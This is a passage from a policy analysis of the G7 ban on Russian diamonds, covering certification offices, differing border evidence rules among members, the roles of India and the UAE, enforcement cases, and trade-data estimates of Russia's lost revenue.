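Statements from Botswana also suggest that the certification office has not opened. In June 2026 Boko thanked Belgium's departing ambassador for Belgian help with cutting, polishing and traceability, but the state news agency's report, carried by allAfrica as *Boko Praises Belgium Ties* (2026), does not mention a certification office. According to The Gazette's *Botswana Positions Diamonds as Global Trust Anchor*, his minerals minister, Bogolo Kenewendo, named partnerships including the KP, the Gemological Institute of America and Tracr when she spoke about why buyers can trust Botswana's stones. These statements do not rule out an opening in the second half of 2026, but the 2025 target date has passed.

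Neither side has publicly explained the delay. A plausible reason is that the office became less urgent. The EU postponed compulsory tracing and then dropped it, so most of the rerouting that Masisi feared never happened. Polished stones cut in India from rough sent from Gaborone can enter Europe without a G7 certificate for the rough, although one would help the importer. Botswana would now be building an expensive office mainly for rough that goes directly to Europe.

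Angola and Namibia have received a weaker offer. In the joint statement, the G7 team promised to keep talking to producers "such as Namibia and Angola" "to consider" more offices. The statement does not name South Africa, though its wording leaves room for other countries. Kenewendo said in 2024 that Angola and Namibia should be able to certify too, and Bamenjo warned that adding only Botswana would not solve the disruption. He told VOA that African producers were "suffering from a problem they did not create".

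### Russia's offer

While the G7 was telling African producers not to worry, Russian officials described the G7's plan as "wild capitalism" that put the prosperity of the global South at risk. IPIS, which quotes the phrase, says the G7 had made this criticism easy by failing to consult.

The latest version of Russia's offer came from the third Russia-Africa summit, held in Moscow on 28 and 29 October 2026. In the summit declaration, Russia and the African participants agreed to promote the KP as the only global intergovernmental mechanism for certifying rough diamonds, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). They also adopted an action plan for 2027 to 2029, which Vladimir Putin announced with Burundi's president, Évariste Ndayishimiye, the current chair of the African Union, according to allAfrica's *Le sommet Russie-Afrique s'achève sur l'adoption d'un plan d'action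 triennal de coopération* (2026). One clause, quoted by RIA Novosti, commits them to encourage cooperation between Russia and the African Diamond Producers Association "to facilitate free trade" in natural rough diamonds and the sustainable development of the industry.

The clauses RIA quotes contain no money, purchase commitments or deadlines. It is hard to see what free trade with Russia would give Botswana or Angola, which sell the same product to the same cutters. If the G7 ban works, it removes their largest competitor from most of the world's jewellery shops. One interviewee in DW's *Sanctions on Russian diamonds* saw the ban as an opportunity for this reason, though African producers resented how the G7 had handled it. Russia has also fallen short on its wider economic promises to Africa, and trade remains far below the level Putin promised, according to The Insider's *Putin's African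 ties* (2026).

But Russia does not need much from African governments. It benefits if they keep defending the KP as the only legitimate scheme and treat G7 certificates as an imposition. They give up nothing by doing so, and it suits many of them anyway. A G7 office in Gaborone would be awkward given the Moscow declaration, though Botswana could run one and remain in the KP, as Belgium does.

### What a coalition can offer outsiders

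The G7 needs African producers to provide accurate origin papers and export figures that it can compare with Dubai's, and would prefer that they not organise opposition in the Kimberley Process. It does not need them to ban Russian stones themselves, since they are not important buyers.

Early consultation would have been the easiest concession to offer. Talks with Botswana, Angola and Namibia in the summer of 2023 would have taken some time, but would probably have produced the plan for a second office a year earlier. They would also have removed the complaint that Masisi, Bamenjo and the Russian government all shared.

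A certifying role is worth more to a producer because it brings skilled jobs and keeps buyers in the country, but it also means the coalition gives up some control. The G7 could limit the risk by placing Belgian inspectors in Gaborone for the first years, reopening a random sample of certified parcels on arrival, and keeping the right to suspend the office. Botswana may find those terms patronising as well, but they are easier to accept than sending every parcel abroad.

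Members can also offer producers help with problems unrelated to the ban. By 2026 many producers were more worried about laboratory-grown stones than about Antwerp. *African Leaders Push Unified Strategy on Natural Diamonds* (Kgosi, 2026) reports that in February Namibia's mines minister, Modestus Amutse, met officials from Botswana and Angola and called for a single African voice to defend natural diamonds. On 10 November, France and Botswana signed a declaration in Paris that only mined stones are diamonds, according to *Botswana, France Sign Natural Diamond Pledge* (Silva Santos, 2026). *Paris diamond signing* (Mguni, 2026) describes France as the global centre of luxury jewellery, so its agreement has some influence on the brands. The declaration required very little of the French government, and Boko had been asking for this kind of recognition since at least June.

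The G7 could usefully offer countries with many small-scale diggers money to register stones at the first sale. Their governments can't easily pay for registration, and without it the G7 cannot tell a digger's stone from a smuggled one.

A coalition has to deliver what it offers. The G7 told Botswana to expect an office in 2025. If that office still has not opened, Angola and Namibia have good reason to ask for a date and a budget before they accept the same promise.

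## Keeping coalition members and trading hubs in line

The G7 has had almost as much trouble with its own members as with the African producers. Every member bans Russian diamonds of half a carat or more, wherever they were cut. But each decides for itself what an importer must show at the border, and the United States, the largest market, asks for little more than a signed letter.

### Five sets of border rules

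Since 1 March 2024, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has required American importers to upload a PDF on company letterhead to the customs computer system. CBP's *Additional Guidance on Non-industrial Diamonds and Diamond Jewelry and Unsorted Diamonds* supplies the text, which certifies that the stones were not "mined, extracted, produced, or manufactured wholly or in part" in Russia, even if they were later transformed elsewhere. One letter covers a whole customs entry, regardless of the number of stones, and does not have to name a mine, a country or a supplier. CBP may ask for supporting documents later. The model text does not match the exemption for old stock. The American licence allows imports of half-carat stones that left Russia before September 2024, but importers using the letter certify that the stones left before March.

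The UK government suggests almost the same sentence, except that the supplier can sign it instead of the importer. British officials may accept this attestation alone, but they can demand further evidence after the goods arrive, and that evidence must be verifiable.

Canada's border agency (CBSA) "strongly encourages" importers to attach an attestation. Its *Customs Notice 24-05* warns that shipments without one, or without any other papers officials request, may face long delays, detention or seizure. Importers of larger polished stones must also use a paper procedure instead of the electronic one, so an officer presumably looks at the file. For rough stones, Canada accepts a mixed-origin Kimberley Process (KP) certificate if an invoice or waybill supports it, whereas in March 2025 the EU stopped accepting certificates that name no countries. The Canadian form is also badly worded, because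 it has importers attest that no diamond in the shipment was in Russia *before* the cut-off dates, rather than after them.

Japan started later than the others. According to an instruction from Japan's customs bureau (2024), its ban on Russian diamonds cut abroad began on 10 May 2024 with a threshold of 1 carat, which fell to half a carat on 2 October, with three months' grace for existing contracts. The ban is law, and customs officers audit importers after the goods have entered, but the rules on evidence are much looser. Under the Japanese economy ministry's guideline for diamond importers (2024), a company sends the ministry a sworn statement and keeps one of four kinds of proof for each import, such as an invoice carrying the American sentence. The ministry's questions and answers on the guideline add that the statement never expires, that importers need not show the proof to customs,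 and that the guideline carries no penalties. They explain that the ministry relies on self-declaration because current trade practice makes it hard to prove a diamond is not Russian.

| Market | What the importer of a polished stone of 0.5 carat or more provides | What officials can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A due diligence statement for the shipment, with invoice and route | Evidence of mining origin; Belgium checks files at random and holds the goods meanwhile |
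| United States | One self-certification per customs entry | Supporting documents |
| United Kingdom | Supply-chain documents if officials request them; a supplier's attestation may be enough | Further evidence, including after import |
| Canada | A paper customs file, preferably with an attestation | Invoices, grading reports, stock records and other papers |
| Japan | A single sworn statement, sent to the economy ministry before the first import | One of four proofs, which the importer keeps |

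EU and US requirements for polished stones differ less than intended, because the EU also ended up accepting a signed statement. The main difference is that a European importer must keep a file of the enquiries that support the statement. The requirements for rough stones differ much more, since only the EU sends all of them to one office that opens the parcels.

### Why the most lenient large market matters most

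Suppose a factory in Surat sells 1,000 carats of polished diamonds a year, 300 of them Russian. It sends 600 carats to the United States, 200 to Europe and 200 to countries without a ban. If European checks caught every Russian diamond and American checks caught none, the factory could send only Botswanan stones to Europe and put the Russian ones in its American parcels. Russia would then sell as much as before, even though none of its diamonds reached Europe.

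If American checks were perfect too, the factory would have 300 carats of Russian stones and demand for only 200. It would have to cut the price, find new customers or buy less Russian rough. Europe alone could not have achieved this, because its share of the factory's sales is too small. Before the ban, IPIS similarly argued that the American consumer market and the Antwerp hub had considerable leverage over the rest of the supply chain if they worked together.

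Resale adds to the problem. A European who buys a loose stone from a New York dealer still has to sign the EU's statement, but the dealer can supply a genuine American customs entry and a written assurance from a reputable firm inside the coalition. An official in Antwerp has little reason to doubt these papers and few means of checking them, although they may be based only on the original importer's letter. In that case, the stone's origin is no more certain than it was when the stone first entered a G7 country.

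Leniency does less harm in a small market. *Japan Joins Ban on Russian Diamonds* (Jeffay, 2023) puts Japan's direct trade in Russian diamonds at under $400,000 in 2022 and calls the country's decision to join largely symbolic. The lenient rules on evidence still matter there because Japanese jewellers buy stones cut in India, but Japan could not absorb all the Russian stones that the United States turned away.

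Large brands may, however, have a reason to apply the European rule everywhere, since a company with shops in both Paris and New York would rather hold one stock of diamonds than two. Reuters reported in May 2024 that about 20 diamond buyers, including the French luxury group LVMH, had joined a Belgian tracing pilot. Retailers that sell mainly in North America don't have this incentive, and they sell a great many diamonds.

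### American support for common tracing

The United States ended up as the lenient member, but it initially supported stricter checks. In December 2023 it joined the other G7 leaders in backing a system to verify rough diamonds. The following month, according to a later JCK article, its embassy in Botswana said importers would need "documentary supply chain evidence". When CBP published its rule, it required only the letter. Sara Yood of the Jewelers Vigilance Committee compared this with the self-declaration already used for seafood, and doubted that customs had the staff to examine documents for every diamond shipment. National Jeweler noted that stricter plans had been discussed, including an EU proposal to send all finished diamonds through a "polished node" that would certify them as non-Russian.

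Reuters reported that by May 2024 American officials were still attending the G7's talks on tracing but were no longer engaging. A US official denied any change of policy. Indian cutters, De Beers and jewellery retailers had lobbied against the plans. Virginia Drosos, chief executive of Signet, the world's largest retailer of diamond jewellery, had written to the government urging it to "stand against" the Belgian solution.

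American policy then briefly moved toward stricter rules. Rapaport's *US to Demand Origin Declaration for Diamonds* describes a CBP notice dated 14 January 2025, six days before President Biden left office, that would have required importers to declare the country of mining from April. The notice did not specify whether importers needed evidence or which sizes of diamond it covered. According to CBP emails quoted in Rapaport's *Diamond Origin Declaration 'Should Be Verifiable,' US Govt. Says*, importers of a stone cut in India would have had to list both India and the country where it was mined. This would have been a clear improvement on the letter, because customs officers can compare a claim of "Botswana" with Botswana's output and the supplier's other shipments, but can do little to check a claim of "not Russia".

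The plan lasted about five weeks. On 21 February CBP changed the starting date to "TBD" (to be determined), as National Jeweler's *Customs Indefinitely Postpones Requirement to Disclose Country of Mining* (2025) reported. Someone who attended a meeting between customs officials and retailers told JCK that the officials had described the January notice as a draft, accepted that it went far beyond the original sanctions, and said any future rule would cover only loose diamonds of half a carat or more. A later notice, CBP's *Planned Implementation of Additional Required Data Elements*, still included plans to collect more information. In September 2026 the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the project remained on hold.

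The change of president explains part of this. A critical report on the Senate Banking Committee's website, presumably by its Democratic minority, finds that the Trump administration abruptly stopped even minimal upkeep of sanctions and export controls. In late 2025, Rubel & Ménasché's *Diamond Trade on Notice as Russian Sanctions May Ease* described President Trump's peace plan for Ukraine as a plausible path to lifting the sanctions. But the self-certification letter and the loss of interest that Reuters described date from Biden's presidency. Both presidents gave way to American jewellers' resistance to tracing.

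The ban is still in force. In August 2026 OFAC renewed its licence for old stones for another year, which suggests the US government does not expect to drop the ban soon.

If Washington dropped the ban alone, companies would have to work out whether other countries' sanctions still applied. An American wholesaler, for example, could lawfully buy Russian stones but would have to keep them apart from anything it might sell to Europe. In a Just Security article on the possible end of the sanctions, a former State Department official who helped lead the American work on them assumes, for simplicity, that every G7 partner lifts its restrictions too.

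### Antwerp's complaint

The American retreat also weakened the other members' rules. The European Commission blamed inconsistent evidence requirements abroad when it gave up compulsory tracing in December 2025. When Japan's ministry wrote its guideline, it had in mind a future law that would build on the G7's tracing system. The G7 never introduced that system, and the guideline remains voluntary.

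AWDC, the Antwerp trade body, complained in February 2025 that Europe was bearing costs its partners avoided. It called for consistent enforcement in all member states, "particularly in key consumer markets such as the United States", and for regular reviews of whether the sanctions worked. It also pointed out that Russia was still exporting large volumes of diamonds to countries outside the G7, where they could enter the trade in polished stones.

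AWDC has a fair point about polished stones, but Antwerp's most expensive duty is inspecting rough, and its main competitor for rough is Dubai rather than New York. A stricter American rule would help Antwerp indirectly. If American buyers wanted proof of where polished stones came from, Indian factories would have more reason to buy rough that already had a G7 certificate, and they would still get that certificate in Antwerp.

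### India

India would lose a great deal by banning Russian rough diamonds, because its factories would have to compete for about a third less rough. India also has no quarrel with Russia that would make the sacrifice attractive at home.

The G7 can do without an Indian ban if Indian factories keep Russian stones separate and keep honest records, which costs less than a ban but is not free. Many exporters already supply declarations and invoices because their American and European customers ask for them. India has not joined the ban, and its cutters told the G7 that the measures were badly designed, bureaucratic and likely to raise prices. The Indian government could help most by auditing each factory's purchases of rough stones against its sales of polished ones, which foreign customs officers cannot do.

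Western governments have had chances to bargain for such help. In August 2025 the United States added a 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, but it did not apply similar pressure over diamonds. When the two governments announced the outline of an interim trade deal in February 2026, the United States offered to remove tariffs on gems and diamonds. The EU, which had concluded its own trade talks with India in January, also offered lower duties on jewellery. As announced, neither offer depended on checks for Russian stones. This was probably the coalition's best opportunity so far, because Indian exporters badly wanted the tariff cuts and a factory audit would have cost them much less than a ban on Russian rough diamonds.

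The G7's position may be weakening over time. Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, told RBC in November 2026 that the market had consolidated around the Gulf states, India and, in part, China, and that Indian demand for diamonds was growing. He also predicted that diamonds would cost more in G7 countries because they had restricted their own supply. Moiseev has an interest in presenting the ban as self-defeating, but if stones documented as non-Russian sell for more, Russian stones sell at a discount, which is one of the ban's aims. That price gap would also let dishonest dealers profit by relabelling Russian stones.

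### The United Arab Emirates

Dubai's interest is simpler. It earns money when stones pass through, whatever their origin, and some traders who find Antwerp too slow or too strict can go there instead. If all of Russia's 2025 output, worth $2.72 billion, had passed through the UAE once, it would have made up about 38 per cent of the country's rough imports that year. The true share must be lower, since Russia also sells elsewhere, but even a fraction of that trade would be a lot of business to give up over a war in which the UAE has not taken sides.

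The Emirates have stayed outside the ban and continue to treat the KP as the proper authority on rough diamonds. Ahmed bin Sulayem, who chaired the KP in 2024 and 2025, also heads the Dubai Multi Commodities Centre, the free zone that houses the city's diamond exchange. But since the EU began to require KP certificates that list every mining country, Emirati officials have had to issue such certificates for dealers who sell mixed parcels in Antwerp. The Emirates therefore help with the ban where their dealers would otherwise lose European customers, even though they have not agreed to do so.

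The G7 could use that dependence further by refusing mixed parcels from Dubai, but this would shut out many African stones traded there, and dealers could send the stones to India instead. A narrower option is to sanction individual trading companies, as Western governments have done with oil traders in the Emirates. Dealers who need dollar accounts and American customers would probably take that threat seriously. But investigators would need evidence against each company, and most of the relevant records are in Dubai.

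### Seizures, sanctions and what they reveal

Few enforcement cases have become public. Modern Jeweler reports that Belgian authorities seized suspected Russian stones worth millions of dollars, but it gives no date, quantity or outcome, so it is unclear whether the stones were Russian. Even if they were, the seizure was small compared with the trade, since $10 million worth would be less than 0.4 per cent of Russia's output in 2025. If any G7 court has convicted an importer under the ban, the case has attracted little notice.

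The EU has had more success in sanctioning sellers. In July 2026 it added the First Diamond Company, a Russian exporter, to its sanctions list, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. The EU's notice says that former Alrosa employees founded the company in May 2022, a month after the United States froze Alrosa's American assets and barred Americans from dealing with it. The EU did not sanction Alrosa itself until January 2024, and it sanctioned the newer exporter more than four years after its founding. A listing freezes a company's assets in the EU and forbids European firms to do business with it. It is much easier than a prosecution because it requires no trial and no proof that any particular stone crossed a border, but it does not punish the European importers.

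Evasion is hard to prosecute because it mostly happens in the paperwork, and the parcel arrives openly with an invoice. Even if prosecutors can show that a stone is Russian, an importer with a supplier's assurance on file can use it as a defence.

So the small number of cases is weak evidence of how many Russian stones get through. If, for example, officials caught 2.5 per cent of false shipments and one catch in ten became public, the chance of exactly one public case in a year would be about 19 per cent with 100 false shipments and about 21 per cent with 1,000. A single case in a year would therefore do almost nothing to show which figure was right. A long run of years without any cases would be evidence against the higher figure, but only if officials were looking equally hard throughout.

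The number of cases found also depends on how closely officials check. Belgium opens parcels and reads files, while American customs mostly collects letters, so a seizure in Antwerp and none in New York would reflect how the two offices work more than where Russian stones go.

Belgium's economy ministry could produce better evidence by publishing the results of its random checks. If it examined 1,000 randomly chosen shipments and found no false files, and if its checks caught half of all false files, then probably fewer than about 0.6 per cent of shipments would have false files. The true catch rate is unknown, but the ministry could estimate it by planting false files and counting how many its checks catch, much as airports test their scanners with dummy weapons.

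## Measuring what the ban did to Russia and to the trade

Even a perfect record of G7 imports would not show how much the ban cost Russia, because Russia can sell the same stones elsewhere. The ban could succeed by reducing Russia's diamond revenue, by forcing it to sell at a discount to similar stones, or by keeping its stones out of G7 shops. Revenue is the easiest of these to follow, through the trade figures of the Kimberley Process (KP) and the accounts of Alrosa. A discount is harder to detect, because the KP publishes only average prices per carat, which also change when a country exports larger or better stones. There is almost no data on Russian stones in G7 shops. In the United States, the largest market, customs does not record which country mined a polished stone, so nobody can count the Russian ones.

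### Russian exports and Alrosa's accounts

The table combines yearly statistics from the Kimberley Process's *Russian Federation* page with the KP's figures for the EU and, for 2025, its global summary.

| Year | Russian output (million carats) | Russian exports (million carats) | Value of Russian exports ($ billion) | Average export price ($ per carat) | EU imports of rough ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
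| 2021 | 39.1 | 48.6 | 4.03 | 83 | 10.4 |
| 2022 | 41.9 | 36.7 | 3.87 | 105 | 9.7 |
| 2023 | 37.3 | 32.4 | 3.68 | 113 | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 37.3 | 30.4 | 2.62 | 86 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 31.5 | 29.8 | 2.54 | 85 | 3.5 |

In 2025 Russia's diamond exports were the lowest since 2009 by both weight and value. But most of the fall in weight came before the G7 ban. In 2021 Russia exported 9.5 million carats more than it mined, evidently from stock, so that year is an unusually high starting point. Between 2023 and 2025 the weight fell by only 8 per cent, while the average price fell by a quarter, with nearly all of the price drop in 2024.

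The Antwerp trade body AWDC sees no such fall. It says in *Trade figures Antwerp diamant industry 2025* (2026) that the sanctions have had "no impact" on the production and sale of Russian rough, and that the price rose from $67.6 a carat in 2021 to $89.4 in 2025. But the second figure is for 2024, and both are the values Russia reported for the diamonds it mined, not its export prices. The average export price was only 3 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2021. Russia did keep finding buyers, as AWDC says, but they did not necessarily pay as much as before.

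Alrosa stopped publishing results after the invasion and resumed in August 2023, so it released its 2022 figures only later, as a comparison for newer results. Its net profit was about 91 billion roubles in 2021, 100 billion in 2022, 85 billion in 2023 and 19 billion in 2024. Revenue held up through 2023, when it was about 323 billion roubles, then fell to about 239 billion in 2024.

In its latest results, for the first half of 2026, Alrosa lost 9.54 billion roubles, compared with a profit of 40.6 billion a year earlier, according to Vedomosti's *«Алроса» завершила полугодие с чистым убытком в 9,5 млрд рублей* (2026). Revenue fell by 33 per cent. Earnings before interest, tax and depreciation fell by more than 60 per cent, to their lowest for a half-year since 2015, according to the business daily Kommersant's *Рентабельность на грани* (2026). Alrosa still mined 11.8 million carats, almost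 as much as a year earlier, according to the news agency Prime's *Добыча алмазов "Алросы" в первом полугодии снизилась на 0,8%* (2026).

Kommersant blames lower diamond prices and a stronger rouble. Alrosa sells mostly for foreign currency and pays its workers in roubles, so a $100 stone brings in 9,000 roubles when the dollar is worth 90 roubles and only 8,000 when it is worth 80. The ban did not cause that exchange-rate loss, so dollar figures are a better guide to the ban's effect.

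### Market share and lost revenue

The European Commission estimated that Russia earned €4 billion a year from diamonds. If a coalition that buys 70 per cent of the world's diamonds completely shuts out Russian stones, Russia's loss depends on whether it can find other buyers. It loses €2.8 billion a year if it finds none for that share, but only €0.4 billion if it sells every stone elsewhere at a 10 per cent discount.

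Russia can avoid most of the larger loss because buyers outside the G7 can switch to its stones from other producers'. Russia mines just under 30 per cent of the world's diamonds by value, and about 30 per cent of consumer demand lies outside the G7, if Rose's estimate is right. In principle, Chinese, Indian and Gulf consumers could buy all the Russian stones while Americans and Europeans bought everyone else's. Russia would then lose only the cost of persuading buyers to switch. In practice, supply would match demand poorly, since shoppers in Mumbai may not want the stones that used to go to New York. Sellers would have to offer a discount, or dealers would mislabel the stones.

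The calculation can use actual exports instead of the assumed €4 billion. Russia exported $3.68 billion of rough diamonds in 2023, so losing 70 per cent of that without finding new buyers would have left it with about $1.1 billion in 2024. It earned $2.62 billion, so it must have found buyers for most of the stones.

No public price series compares Russian stones with similar ones from elsewhere, so the discount can only be estimated. If the ban caused the whole fall in the export price in 2024, the discount was 24 per cent and cost Russia about $820 million. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that prices would not have fallen without the ban. The other $230 million or so of that year's fall in export revenue came from exporting fewer carats.

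AWDC says the stones that used to come to Antwerp now go mainly to India and Dubai. Armenia, which belongs to a customs union with Russia, may have been another route. Its imports of rough diamonds rose from $337 million in 2023 to $2.07 billion in 2024, according to the Kimberley Process's *Armenia*. They must have fallen below $875 million in 2025, because Armenia was not among that year's five largest importers. The KP's totals do not identify the sellers, but Russia probably did not supply all of the 2024 imports, because its remaining exports would then have averaged only about $26 a carat.

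### The ban and the slump

The ban began during one of the worst slumps in the history of the trade. The value of diamonds mined worldwide fell from $16 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2025. Laboratory-grown stones are one cause. AWDC says their average price has fallen from $1,800 a carat in 2018 to $73, and couples buying an engagement ring can now get a much larger stone for the same money. Chinese demand for diamond jewellery also weakened well before the ban.

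The United States raised its tariff on Indian goods, including polished diamonds, to 50 per cent in August 2025, too late to explain the fall in Russian export prices in 2024. American shoppers also kept spending on jewellery. AWDC reports that the American jewellery market grew by 5.6 per cent in 2025, although people bought fewer pieces.

Observers disagree about how much of the 2024 fall was due to the ban. *Russian Diamond Exports Fall to Decade Low* (The Moscow Times, 2025) attributes it to both sanctions and the global downturn. Alexey Kalachev, an analyst at the Russian broker Finam, thought sanctions had had little impact, according to *Russia supplies 32 pct of global diamond in 2024* (The Star, 2025). He argued that if they had worked, a global shortage would have pushed diamond prices up. That would follow if the ban had kept Russian stones off the world market, but a ban that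 sends them to other buyers can lower the price Russia gets without causing a general shortage.

Comparing Russia with other exporters is a better way to separate the two causes. Russia's share of the value of world rough exports fell from 10.14 per cent in 2023 to 8.7 per cent in 2024, the first year of the ban, then recovered to 10.05 per cent in 2025, according to Prime's *Доля России в мировом экспорте алмазов превысила 10%* (2026).

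If Russian exports had fallen at the same rate as everyone else's after 2023, they would have been worth about $3.09 billion in 2024 and $2.57 billion in 2025. Actual exports fell short by about $470 million in 2024 and almost nothing in 2025.

The ban also caused part of the fall in EU exports, because Antwerp used to re-export many Russian stones. Comparing Russia with a group of exporters that includes the EU therefore understates Russia's loss. Leaving out the EU raises the estimated loss to about $640 million in 2024 and $220 million in 2025.

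| What would have happened without the ban | Russia's loss in 2024 | Russia's loss in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports stay at their 2023 level | $1.06 billion | $1.14 billion |
| Exports fall at the same rate as all other countries' | $0.47 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Exports fall at the same rate as all other countries' except the EU's | $0.64 billion | $0.22 billion |

The second and third rows together suggest that Russia lost between 9 and 14 per cent of its expected export revenue over the two years. That is close to the assumed discount of 10 per cent, although part of the loss came from selling fewer stones. The estimate assumes that the ban was the only reason Russia's exports changed differently from other countries'. It also starts in 2023, when American sanctions on Alrosa had been in force for more than a year, so it leaves out any damage they had done by then.

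Starting the comparison in 2021 gives a different result. From then until 2025, Russian exports fell by 37 per cent and the rest of the world's by 47 per cent. Russia's share of exports in 2021 was only 8.5 per cent, according to the KP's summary for that year, which is lower than its share in 2025. These figures give little sign of a large lasting loss. The evidence for a real effect therefore comes mainly from 2024, when Russian exports fell much faster than others' just as the ban began.

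### The comparison with De Beers

De Beers sells to many of the same cutters as Alrosa and faces no sanctions. Its parent company, Anglo American, reported that De Beers' revenue fell from about $5.6 billion in 2021 to $4.3 billion in 2023 and $3.3 billion in 2024. In 2024, De Beers' revenue fell by about 23 per cent, Russian diamond exports by 29 per cent, and Alrosa's revenue, converted into dollars, by roughly a third. Alrosa did worse in the first year of the ban, but the gap of 6 to 10 percentage points is small compared with the fall at both companies. From 2021 to 2024, De Beers' revenue fell by 41 per cent, more than Russia's exports did.

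Average prices are harder to interpret because they also depend on which stones are sold. Botswana's average export price rose slightly, from $136 a carat in 2023 to $138 in 2024, according to TheGlobalEconomy.com's *Botswana*, while Russia's fell by 24 per cent. Not all of that difference is due to the stones being Russian, because De Beers, which mines most of Botswana's diamonds, sold a larger share of expensive stones that year. Its average price rose by about 3 per cent, although its index of prices for comparable stones fell by about 20 per cent.

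That index is the better benchmark. If Russian prices had fallen only as much as the market, by 20 per cent, Russia's average would have dropped from $113 to about $91 a carat. It was actually $86, which implies a discount of about 5 per cent, or roughly $130 million on the year's exports. Russia's mix of stones may also have changed, so the true discount could easily have been zero or 10 per cent.

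Unsanctioned producers had mixed results in 2025. The value per carat mined rose by 18 per cent in Angola but fell by 22 per cent in Canada and, according to the Kimberley Process's *Namibia*, by 18 per cent in Namibia. In Russia it fell by 3 per cent. Canada is a useful comparison because its diamonds had nearly the same average value as Russia's in 2024. India's gem export council, GJEPC, reported a 45 per cent rise in the value of Botswana's output in *Russia Still Leads in Rough Diamond Output, But Botswana’s Value Jumps 45%*. Angola and Botswana also exported more by value than in 2024, while Russia exported slightly less. In November 2026, Silva Santos reported a 37 per cent fall in De Beers' price per carat, which makes Alrosa's poor results this year look more like part of an industry-wide crisis than a delayed effect of sanctions.

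The comparison assumes that the slump hit both companies equally and that they reacted in the same way, but their reactions differed somewhat. De Beers can hold back stones when prices are low, which reduces its revenue that year even if it loses no customers. Kommersant's *Поставки в ограненном объеме* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 some analysts thought De Beers was doing the opposite and destabilising the market by selling more. Extra sales by De Beers lower the prices Alrosa can get. De Beers also owned jewellery and laboratory-grown businesses, so its revenue reflects more than rough diamonds. If the ban sent Alrosa's customers to De Beers, comparing the two companies exaggerates the damage to Alrosa.

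### What the ban cost Antwerp and others

Antwerp's total diamond trade fell from $37.5 billion in 2021 to $19.1 billion in 2025, according to AWDC. RIA Novosti's *Стоимость экспорта алмазов странами ЕС снизилась на 26 процентов* (2026) reports that the EU's rough diamond exports were worth less in 2025 than in any year since at least 2004. AWDC attributes the decline to the ban and to lower mining output, weaker demand and falling prices. It says Russia supplied about a third of Antwerp's rough diamonds before the sanctions.

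The loss of Russian stones and the slump can together account for almost the whole fall in the EU's rough diamond imports, from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.5 billion in 2025. Without the third that came from Russia, imports in 2021 would have been about $6.9 billion. If the rest had then shrunk by 47 per cent, as world rough exports did, the EU would have imported $3.7 billion worth in 2025. That leaves little of the fall to attribute to dealers who moved away to avoid Antwerp's paperwork. But the calculation is rough and sensitive to the size of the Russian share, so some dealers may still have moved.

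That share is uncertain. A third of the EU's 2021 imports would be about $3.5 billion, or 86 per cent of Russia's diamond exports that year, but the Commission puts EU imports from Russia at only €1.5 billion. Part of the difference may be Russian stones that reached Antwerp through other countries. If the Commission's figure is more accurate, the loss of Russian stones explains less of Antwerp's decline.

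The ban probably sped up a shift to Dubai that was already under way. EU imports fell by 29 per cent in 2023, before the G7 ban, as the market weakened and some dealers avoided Alrosa because of American sanctions. In 2025 EU imports fell by another 20 per cent, while the United Arab Emirates' rough imports fell by less than 2 per cent. DMCC, the free zone that hosts Dubai's diamond exchange, says the city's trade in polished natural diamonds grew by nearly 25 per cent that year, to $18.7 billion.

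Indian cutters had more paperwork, but they may have paid less for Russian rough once European buyers had left. India's rough imports fell from $12.2 billion in the KP's 2024 summary to $11.1 billion in 2025. The American tariff is a more obvious cause than the ban, since it made Indian polished stones more expensive in their largest market.

The ban gave G7 jewellers a reason to buy from African producers instead of Russia, but any benefit was too small to prevent a downturn in Botswana. Its economy shrank by 3 per cent in 2024, and the government expected a further fall of nearly 1 per cent in 2025, according to The Independent, which blames laboratory-grown stones and weak demand. Debswana, the joint venture between Botswana and De Beers, suspended work at some mines. By December 2025 the country had 12 million carats in stock, nearly double its target. With so many unsold stones available,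 G7 buyers had little reason to pay a premium for non-Russian diamonds, which also suggests that the Russian discount was small.

### Russia's responses

Russia's first response was to hold stones back. From 2022 to 2025 it mined about 19 million carats more than it exported. Russian cutters used some of these, and the rest presumably went into stock. In 2025 Russia also cut output by about 16 per cent. According to Kommersant, mining companies did this to stabilise prices. Export figures may overstate Russia's eventual loss, since the owner of the stockpiled stones can still sell them if prices recover.

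The Russian state can buy some of this stock through Gokhran, the finance ministry's store of precious metals and gems. It bought heavily during the 2009 financial crisis, when Russia mined 34.8 million carats and exported only 14.7 million. This time the ministry has been more cautious. In September 2026 deputy finance minister Alexei Moiseev said it had not decided on purchases for the year but would make some small ones, according to Prime's *Минфин не исключил небольшие закупки алмазов в Гохран в течение года* (2026). State purchases would support Alrosa's finances, but the money would come from the budget the G7 wants to squeeze.

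A bigger change came in August 2026, when Vladimir Putin signed a decree creating a cluster of approved diamond cutters in Yakutia and the Smolensk region. Mining companies will have to offer rough stones to these cutters before selling elsewhere. The government also plans an 8 per cent duty on exports of rough and partly processed stones of 0.45 carats or more. IDEX's *Russia Curbs Open Rough Market, Introduces 8% Export Duty on Diamonds* reports that the finance ministry postponed the duty from September 2026 to 1 March 2027, when the decree takes effect.

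The duty's stated aim is to make exporting rough stones less profitable and encourage cutting in Russia, according to the business news site BFM.ru's *Россия введет экспортную пошлину на алмазы* (2026). On exports worth $2.54 billion, the duty could raise at most about $200 million a year, nearly as much as the higher estimate of what the ban cost Russia in 2025. The government would collect this money, but Alrosa would probably pay most of it, because foreign cutters can buy elsewhere if it raises its prices. Moiseev nevertheless said the duty would not harm Alrosa's finances, according to Vedomosti.

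The plan would also close a legal route to Russia's richest former customers, though it would bring cutting jobs home. Small Russian stones cut in India can enter the G7 because they fall below the ban's size threshold, but the direct ban covers stones cut in Smolensk whatever their size. Exports to Armenia and the other members of the customs union would be exempt from the duty, so cutters there could become more important.

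### The Russian and European verdicts

The Russian finance ministry claimed on 30 November 2026 that G7 certification had failed, basing its argument on Russia's importance in the market, RBC reported. Moiseev also said he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond, according to Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026).

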